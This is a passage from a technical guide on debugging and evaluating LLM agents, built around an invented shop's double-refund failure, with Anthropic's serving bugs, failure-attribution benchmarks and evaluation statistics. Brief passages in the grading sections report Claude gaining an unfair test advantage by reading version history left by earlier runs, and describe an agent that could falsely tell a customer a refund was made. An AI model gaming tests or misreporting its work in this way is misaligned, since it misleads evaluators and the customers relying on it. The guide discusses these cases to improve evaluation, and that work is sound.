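Engineers can also deliberately create the conditions for a failure, which is called fault injection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that injects faults at the same points where it records OpenTelemetry spans. It can delay a tool call, make it time out, or make it return a malformed result. It also marks the affected span, so engineers can compare the run with a normal one step by step.

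To reproduce the double refund, the shop has to make the dummy payment system pay the refund and then hold back its confirmation for more than five seconds. If the test software only raises a timeout error, without contacting the payment system, there is no first refund and a retry is the correct response.

The engineers take 300 saved conversations and run each one twice, once with the timeout and once without. They count refunds in the dummy system's accounts, because the agent's trace can miss a payment. Suppose they find 57 double refunds with the timeout and none without it. The timeout then produces a double refund about 19% of the time, close to the 20% that the shop saw in live conversations with a timeout. If the rate had been 3%, something else about those live conversations, such as a trimmed prompt, would have to explain most of the failures. Neither result would explain the 20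 double refunds a day that happen without a timeout.

Random variation can look like the effect of a fault. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times per condition, and the runs with the delay took 48 seconds longer on average. The researchers suggest the delay cascaded through later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't change the text the agents read, so ordinary variation between runs seems more likely to explain most of the difference. The median increase was only 14 seconds, which suggests that a few very slow runs raised the average.

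### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Reproducing a failure can be difficult even for a model's developer. According to Anthropic's September 2025 account, one of its three serving bugs, a routing error, began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Engineers corrected the routing logic on 4 September.

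The bug that put Thai words into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code came from a configuration error on 25 August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

The compiler bug arose because Anthropic's software computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes excluded the most probable token when choosing the next one. Engineers noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

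The workaround had been hiding another fault, this one in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method could return badly wrong results, but only with some model configurations and batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It later switched to an exact method. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic this bug or the corrupted output affected.

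Anthropic says the evaluations missed the bugs partly because of noise and partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. As a rough illustration of the noise, if a model passes 80% of a 500-task evaluation, the standard error is 1.8 points, while a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, with one request per task, would lower the score by less than a point. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to a routine load-balancing change.

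Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the search because engineers often lacked the failing prompts they needed for a replay, particularly when users had not submitted the conversation as feedback. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on its production systems, and build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

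An API customer can test for a change by comparing new replies with older stored ones. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed such a test to check resellers of model access. Each prompt instructs the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the frequencies of their choices serve as a fingerprint. The test uses five prompts, with 1,000 stored replies and 50 new ones for each. A chi-squared test compares the old and new frequencies for each prompt, and a formula combines the five results into one p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. The test flags a possible change if the p-value is 5% or less.

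With 250 new requests, the test was right over 99.5% of the time for each of four models and cost under five US cents per check. With 50 requests, it was right 91.5% of the time for GLM-5.3. These accuracy figures average over 15 substituted models and only one unchanged model, so a false alarm rate of 5% would lower them by just 0.3 points. A shop that ran the test every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It could reduce them by using a stricter threshold or repeating the test after each alarm.

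The test can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed. It did so at least 99% of the time when Miao and colleagues kept using DeepSeek Flash but added instructions such as a request for lowercase answers.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only 15 requests per check. They look for prompts on which the first token of the reply varies at temperature 0 because two or more tokens are almost tied. Rounding and batch effects help make such prompts fairly common. A small change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. If two tokens are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that three replies from an unchanged model will all start with the same token, which would look like a change. With ten replies, the chance is 0.2%. The method uses only three replies per prompt but averages the results over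 five prompts.

In tests on deliberately altered open models, a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one of them, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

Some APIs also return token probabilities, which allow a more sensitive test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detected a single step of additional training from one output token per request. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, instead used token frequencies in ordinary replies, and could distinguish six models with a few thousand tokens from each. This method would need no extra requests, but the shop's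 token frequencies probably also depend on what its customers ask.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that substitutes another model for part of the traffic, but an accidental fault can also affect only some requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a check with 15 independent requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected request. A check with 250 would have included two on average, too few to shift the frequencies noticeably.

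## Finding the step that caused a failure

The trace of the double refund contains four model calls and three tool calls below its top span. To prevent another double refund, engineers at the invented shop need to know which of these seven operations to change. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They test solutions on benchmarks made up of failed runs with the responsible step already marked.

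### What makes a step decisive

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. This can be later than the first mistake, because another part of the system may have the job of catching it. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 5. Step 5 is decisive because the run could have recovered until then.

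In the shop's trace, the first refund call timed out, but the model could still have avoided the failure by looking up the order. Failure became inevitable when the model issued a second refund request. If the payment system was supposed to reject duplicates, though, the decisive step would be the resulting refund call, where that check failed. An engineer can't settle this from the trace alone, because it doesn't show which component was responsible for preventing duplicate refunds.

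Other papers call a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and they usually choose the earliest such step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in one run may qualify. In the example of the invented fact, correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have saved the run, so the decisive step is step 3 under this definition and step 5 under the first.

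### Why experts disagree

For their benchmark, TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues had three people experienced in debugging such systems label the component and step responsible for each failure. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. According to the paper, the annotators divided the traces evenly in the first round, so it is unclear how many traces the two figures cover.

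Some disagreement between annotators is unavoidable because they have to judge what would have happened if a step had been corrected. Many runs also contain several errors. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, marks every error in a run instead of one decisive step, and has 841 errors in 148 traces. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found more than one faulty span in 81% of the 143 TRAIL traces they examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*.

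Later errors can also look worse than the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plausible but wrong tool argument that leads to a series of error messages and failed retries. A method that scores each step separately may pick the last retry as the cause.

### How automated methods search a trace

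The simplest method is to give a language model the whole transcript and prompt it to identify the component and step that caused the failure. A model used to assess another system's output is called a model judge. The step-by-step method shows the judge one more step at a time and stops when the judge identifies the newest step as the start of the failure, so the judge never sees the later consequences. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the run that contains the error, then picks again within that half, until one step is left. This takes only five answers for a run of 32 steps, but after one wrong answer the search can't get back to the half that contains the error.

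Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that navigates the trace. The agent can list the outputs of all steps, open the full input and output of any step, and choose when to submit an answer.

AgentRx, another method from 2026, checks the run against explicit constraints. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), it derives these from the tools' schemas, the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts. It then gives the confirmed violations to a model judge, which identifies the step. For the invented refund agent, a constraint might forbid a refund call while an earlier refund on the same order has no confirmed result, and the second refund call would violate it. Madvil and colleagues object that AgentRx needs constraints for each domain. The constraints also don't help it find a mistake that none of them covers.

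The last method re-runs the system. In Chen and colleagues' version, the navigating agent names up to three steps that may have caused the failure and describes what each should have produced. Software then replays the run up to one of these steps, changes that step's input to steer the model away from the mistake, and observes the next three steps. The diagnosis gains support if those three steps go as expected and the original problem does not return.

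### Accuracy on TraceElephant

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs. Of these, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 91 come from Magentic-One, in which one agent directs a fixed set of specialists. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge and gave it the correct answer or the test results along with the trace.

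| Method | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that navigates the trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Navigation plus re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The component that caused a failure is easier to find than the step because there are fewer candidates. Runs of Captain-Agent and Magentic-One average 20 to 29 model calls but involve only a handful of agents. The navigating agent's accuracy at finding the step fell from 30% to 26% when it wasn't given the correct answer. The shop's accounts, which show one refund too many, are its equivalent of the correct answer.

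The re-runs added three percentage points. Based on the percentages for each system, that is two more correct steps per system, or six across 220 failures, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Withholding part of the record had a larger effect. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs to each step, the navigating agent's accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 19%. Removing the metadata, which describes the agents' configuration and the system's design, lowered it to 23%, and removing both lowered it to 17%. Accuracy at identifying the responsible component fell less, from 66% to 54% with both removed. A log of outputs shows what each component did but not what it had read first, such as the message that the refund agent received after its timeout.

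Early errors were the hardest to find, at least in Magentic-One. Accuracy in identifying the decisive step was 8% when it fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third.

### The best results of late 2026

An earlier benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failures and records only what the agents produced. The best methods in the original paper found the right step in about 25% of the short runs (9 steps on average) and 9% of the long ones (29 steps on average).

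Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent commercial models directly which step caused the failure. The models named the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The long-run scores are all multiples of 1/28, which implies that the test set had only 28 long runs, so the models differ by at most four runs.

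DeFA, a method from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, has some of the highest scores. It first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then looks for suspicious steps and traces their sources and effects through this map. Finally, a judge compares the candidates and asks of each whether a correction would have saved the run. The judge only predicts the answer, since DeFA doesn't re-run anything. These are the scores on all of Who&When with the model GLM-5.2:

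| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA's advantage is almost entirely in naming the exact step. An engineer willing to read three steps either side of the answer would do nearly as well with the simplest method, which makes one model call, while DeFA makes about nine. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, the simplest method is slightly better at getting within three steps. DeFA's accuracy also falls to 17% on runs of 33 to 130 steps, and Huo and colleagues list finding root causes in long runs among the field's open problems.

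There has been less progress on TraceElephant. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks steps with a small network trained on the activations that an open model computes as it processes the transcript. It found the right step in 36% of Captain-Agent failures and 27% of Magentic-One failures. Chen and colleagues' navigating agent had scored 31% on each. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, which also uses activations and does not see the correct answer, reached 36% and 23% with one of its models. ReCast is more useful for shortlisting steps than for picking one, because its top five included the right step in 78% of Captain-Agent failures.

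Madvil and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 to find errors in TRAIL's traces. When the model read a whole trace at once, 29% of the spans it flagged in research tasks matched a marked error, compared with 7% in coding tasks. When it judged spans one at a time within the researchers' framework, the figures were 82% and 86%. This measure doesn't count missed errors. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

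Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. On Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, Deng and colleagues report 68% to 72% for a judge that reads the whole transcript, while Jin and colleagues report 21% to 33%. They used different models and different samples of runs, and Deng and colleagues accepted any of several answers for some runs. The gap is far larger than most differences between methods in either paper.

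### Rules that ignore the content

A method can score well without using the contents of a run if the steps labelled as the cause of failure tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif tested this in October 2026 with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. On three sets of failures by airline and shop customer-service agents, always picking the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse on all three.

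Most of these failures were omissions: the agent gave up or passed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. No step had made failure inevitable, so the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, almost always at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif explained this convention to a judge, its accuracy rose to 85% on one airline set and 31% on another. Much of its apparent error had come from using a different definition of "decisive" from the one behind the labels.

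They also checked how often a failure has a true decisive step. For each point in a failed run, software applied the remaining correct actions to the database and tested whether the database could still reach the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step that put that state out of reach. In a set of 38 failures with such a step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%).

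The share ranges from 87% of failures in a set of telecom support tasks to 8% for a coding agent. The coding agent's figure rises to 52% if the known repair only has to fit the changed code, rather than make the software pass its tests.

The invented shop has both kinds of failure. When the agent issues a second refund, money leaves the account, so the failure has a decisive step unless the agent can reverse the payment. When the agent passes a customer to a human for no good reason, the failure is an omission, and engineers would do better to ask what the agent should have done than to look for a faulty step.

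The best results on Who&When are well above what a method would get by always naming the first or last step. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the benchmark's short runs, and always naming the last is right in 12% of its long ones. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results and found that six were clearly better than these rules, although the original benchmark's best result on long runs was worse. They didn't check DeFA or ReCast, which also beat these rules. ReCast scored 45% on short runs and 33% on long ones. DeFA scored 53% overall, compared with about 15% for using the better rule on each group.

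### Injected and natural failures

Researchers often inject errors into runs to get many labelled failures with little effort. Who&When Pro does this by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. Researchers therefore know the faulty step in advance, but the injection can leave signs that natural errors don't.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier on single steps, without the rest of the run. It found the step with the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system in Who&When Pro and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, was right in 59%.

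Judges trained on these labels came to depend on where the reasoning stopped. They scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Three judges not trained on the labels lost at most 9 points in the same test.

AFTraj, another benchmark, tests whether a method can identify the first faulty turn. Its test set has 108 injected and 55 natural failures.

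| Method | Injected | Natural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The trained classifiers lose more than half their accuracy on natural failures, while the untrained judges' accuracy changes much less. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the set is injected. Among the 68 failures in tool-using tasks, the gaps are smaller and could be due to chance.

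These results cast doubt on ReCast's highest score, 91% on Who&When Pro, which it reached after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, but a method trained this way could learn to recognize the traces that injected errors leave. DeFA scored 80% on the same benchmark without such training. Even so, injected errors seem easier to find, since the simplest method in the same comparison scored 70% on Who&When Pro and 18% on Who&When. For a company diagnosing its own agents, whose failures are natural, DeFA's 53% is a better guide than its 80%.

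### Turning a diagnosis into evidence

Engineers can use an automated diagnosis to decide where to look first. For short runs, the step it identifies is right about half the time, and for long runs it is probably wrong. It identifies the right component more reliably, about two-thirds of the time or slightly more. The accompanying explanation is not a reason to trust the diagnosis more, because the judge would explain a wrong step just as fluently.

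Diagnosing many failures helps only so much, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. If the shop ran a judge on all 100 of a day's double refunds and it marked the second refund call as the faulty step in 70 of them, all 70 diagnoses could be wrong for the same reason, for example because the judge tends to pick the most visible symptom.

A counterfactual re-run tests the diagnosis directly. Engineers restore the run to just before the suspected step, replace that step with a correct one, and let the system finish. For the double refund, they would replace the model's request for a second refund with a request to look up the order, using a dummy payment system in which the first refund has gone through.

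Engineers also need a comparison group of re-runs from the same point with nothing changed, because a random failure often doesn't recur on a second attempt. Suppose 50 of 200 unchanged runs end in a double refund, but only 4 of 200 corrected runs do. The rate falls from 25% to 2%, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 17 to 29 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model's choice at that step affects the outcome in this conversation. A single corrected re-run without a double refund would have been weak evidence, because 75% of the unchanged runs avoided one too.

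The correction should change as little as possible. Chen and colleagues tell the model which mistake to avoid when they re-run it, and this hint could prevent a failure that began elsewhere. They also stop each re-run after three steps, because later steps add more random variation. They say their method checks whether a step is locally responsible, not whether correcting it would have saved the whole task.

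Engineers should test the other suspected steps in the same way, since more than one correction may work. In the previous section's example, a clearer message after the timeout cut the model's requests for a second refund from 23% to 9%. The tool's message and the model's reply to it both contributed to the failure, and the message may be easier to change. Adding a duplicate check to the payment system might be better than changing either, because it would also stop second refunds unrelated to a timeout.

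Sometimes the corrected runs still fail. Chen and colleagues found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step doesn't prevent them. If 40 of the shop's 200 corrected runs still ended in a double refund, the engineers would have to look at what happens after the order lookup. For example, the harness might be removing the lookup's result from the prompt before the model can use it.

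## Evaluation before release

Engineers at the invented shop now know that the wording of a timeout message contributes to double refunds. Before they release an agent with a clearer message, they need evidence that it issues fewer double refunds and still does the rest of its job. They get this from an evaluation, a set of tasks with a rule for grading the results.

### From failures to tasks

Building an evaluation starts with reading. An engineer reads 100 conversations that ended in complaints, writes a short note on what went wrong in each, and groups the notes that describe the same problem. At the invented shop, the groups might look like this:

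| Failure type | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Second refund on the same order | 31 |
| Refund refused although the policy allows it | 24 |
| Customer passed to a human for no good reason | 19 |
| Wrong policy quoted | 14 |
| Other | 12 |

The names should be specific. A single category called "refund errors" would combine the first two rows, which need opposite corrections.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, because changes to a young product tend to have large effects. Fifty tasks per version are enough to detect a large regression, since a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% would be statistically significant about 96% of the time.

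Each task specifies a starting state, an input and a condition for success. For the double refund, the starting state is an order for one kettle and a dummy payment system that pays the first refund but delays its confirmation by more than five seconds. The input is the customer's complaint. The agent succeeds if the dummy accounts show exactly one refund at the end. Each task should also include a reference solution, an example run that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable. Anthropic considers a task clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on any attempt.

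The test set also needs cases where the suspect behaviour is correct. For example, a customer who bought two kettles and found both broken should get two refunds. If every task counted a second refund as an error, an agent that never issued a second refund would get full marks.

### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Example at the invented shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Count the refunds in the dummy accounts | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
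| Model judge | Decide whether the reply explains the refund clearly | Makes mistakes and can change its verdict between runs |
| Human | Settle disputed cases and check the judge | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic advises grading with code wherever possible. A model judge works better with a separate prompt for each quality it grades and an option to answer "unknown". Engineers should compare its grades with human experts' grades, which also lets them correct for its error rate.

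It is usually better to grade an agent's result than the steps it took. The grader should check the result in the accounts, because an agent can tell a customer that her refund is on its way when no payment has been made. A grader that requires a particular sequence of tool calls will also fail agents that find another valid sequence. Comparing the result with an expected answer can reject good solutions too. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better outcome than the expected answer.

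Graders can also be too lenient. Anthropic's guide includes an example evaluation for a refund agent. It requires an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message, and checks that the refund has gone through and the support ticket is closed. It doesn't count the refunds, so an agent that issued the refund twice could pass.

Every run should start from a fresh copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

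### Repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and it lowered one model's average score from 31% to 20%. Engineers should therefore test at the temperature they use in production.

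Results on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of agent configurations finished their task in some runs but not in others.

Two metrics summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the probability that all eight runs succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, or nearly 100%. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can try several solutions and keep the one that passes its tests. Pass^k is the better measure for a refund agent, which gets one attempt per customer and can't take back a payment by trying again.

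The 43% figure applies when every task has the same 90% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeded on nine-tenths of the tasks and always failed on the rest, its average success rate and both metrics would all be 90%. Engineers therefore compute the metrics for each task and then average them across tasks. If a task succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, its pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all *m* runs. For example, eight successes in ten runs give a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

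One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents succeeded in 34% of runs. It solved 53% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 16% in all five (pass^5). If it had had a 34% chance of success on every task, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others. Many of its failures will happen again, so they are worth reading individually.

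### How many tasks are enough

If an agent succeeds on 90% of 200 independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 points. If a new version scores 87% on 200 other tasks, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, which is larger than the drop. An evaluation of this size would detect a real three-point drop only about 15% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

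*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V*/*δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *V* is the variance of the difference on one task. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). When the versions run on separate tasks, *V* is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.203. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% then takes about 1,770 tasks per version.

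Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. Engineers run both versions on the same tasks and compare the results task by task, so a hard task no longer counts against only one version. If only the old version succeeds on 6% of tasks and only the new version succeeds on 3%, *V* falls to 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or 0.089, and the evaluation needs about 780 tasks.

Running each task several times further reduces the number of tasks needed, because averaging shrinks the part of *V* that comes from randomness between runs. If randomness accounts for 0.08 of the 0.089, ten runs per task bring the requirement down to about 150 tasks. That takes 1,500 runs per version instead of 780, but a run usually takes less human time than writing a task, which takes hours. More runs can't make up for a lack of variety in the tasks, though. Running ten tasks a thousand times each gives a very precise measurement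 of performance on those ten tasks only.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, when both models answered the same questions, randomness between runs usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the smallest statistically significant difference between models that solve about half the tasks is 11 points with separate questions and single runs. Using the same questions for both models or averaging over repeated runs reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

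All these calculations assume that tasks are independent. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. If the shop made 200 tasks by rewording 20 conversations ten times each, they might give little more information than 20 tasks. Mistakes like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The open-source library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, related tasks and sample sizes.

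The shop can test with fewer conversations by concentrating on those where the failure is common. Suppose its new message cuts double refunds after a timeout from 20% to 5%. Detecting this takes just over 70 timeout conversations per version. In ordinary traffic, the same improvement lowers the overall rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, and detecting that would take about 6,000 conversations per version. However, tasks chosen this way don't show how often the failure will occur in live use.

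Differences between the machines that run the tests can change a score, and adding more tasks won't correct for them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, looser limits mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they also let the agent try approaches that needed more memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match.

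### Ablation

Ablation means removing one component and measuring what changes. The shop's system prompt might contain the instruction "Resolve complaints in as few messages as possible", which could encourage the agent to retry a refund without looking up the order. Engineers would run the same tasks with and without that instruction. If double refunds fall from 19% to 8% without it, the instruction contributes to the failure.

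The result of removing a line applies only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. If two lines both encourage haste, removing either one may have no visible effect because the other still encourages it. Engineers can remove both together, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs. Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If engineers test 20 lines that have no effect, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. A second run on new tasks will expose most of these false alarms.

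### The Claude Code regressions of spring 2026

Anthropic used ablation to find the last of the three changes that had made Claude Code worse. None of them affected the API.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, then again at every turn because of a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
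| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a misjudged trade-off. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that at medium effort the model was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default and told users how to change the setting. Most users kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The evaluations had detected the loss of quality but couldn't measure how much users would mind.

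The second change was meant to save time and money for users who returned to an old session. Anthropic caches recently processed prompts so that the next request costs less, but the cached copy expires when a session sits idle. The next request must then process the whole conversation again, so the change was meant to shorten it by deleting old reasoning first. The bug repeated the deletion at every turn, which kept invalidating the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

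Only sessions that had been idle for over an hour had this bug, so a test without a pause that long could not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

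The third change limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. Engineers found the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when they ran their ablations on a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic then withdrew the limits.

The 3% drop is uncertain because Anthropic didn't publish the number of tasks or a margin of error, and one drop among many evaluations could be chance. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance less likely, but not by much if both ran on the same few tasks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites as further support a user who wrote a script to counteract the length limits and reported better output, but one user's impression without a comparison adds little. Withdrawing the limits was still sensible because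 the downside of longer replies was small.

Complaints had begun in early March, but Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. Its staff often used a different build from the one customers had, and the company now wants more staff to use the public build. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

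### Faulty graders and answer keys

A flawed test can also cause a low score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check answers marked wrong on six benchmarks, along with the questions and reference answers. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from the grader, and 19 from the model.

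Some of the grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave no marks. One of the faulty questions asked for an energy to three decimal places without defining its units of spin, which left two possible answers that differed by a factor of four.

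The scores for GPT-5.6-Sol rose sharply after the corrections:

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

The score on HLE-Physics rose because the audit removed questions. It corresponds to about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it. The physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong in an earlier round. Any faulty question that the model had happened to get "right" stayed in, so the corrected score is somewhat too high.

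CMT-Benchmark gives cleaner evidence because the grading method stayed the same when the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on 56 questions with their original wording, graded against reference answers the physicists had worked out themselves. The low published score therefore seems to be due more to the grading than to the questions, although that score covered all 70 questions rather than these 56.

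Agent evaluations have the same problem. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader marked 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive harness. Anthropic says that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken, and it recommends reading the transcripts before trusting any score. At the shop, engineers should read some successful runs too, because a grader that misses a second refund will mark the run as a success.

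### Models that recognise a test

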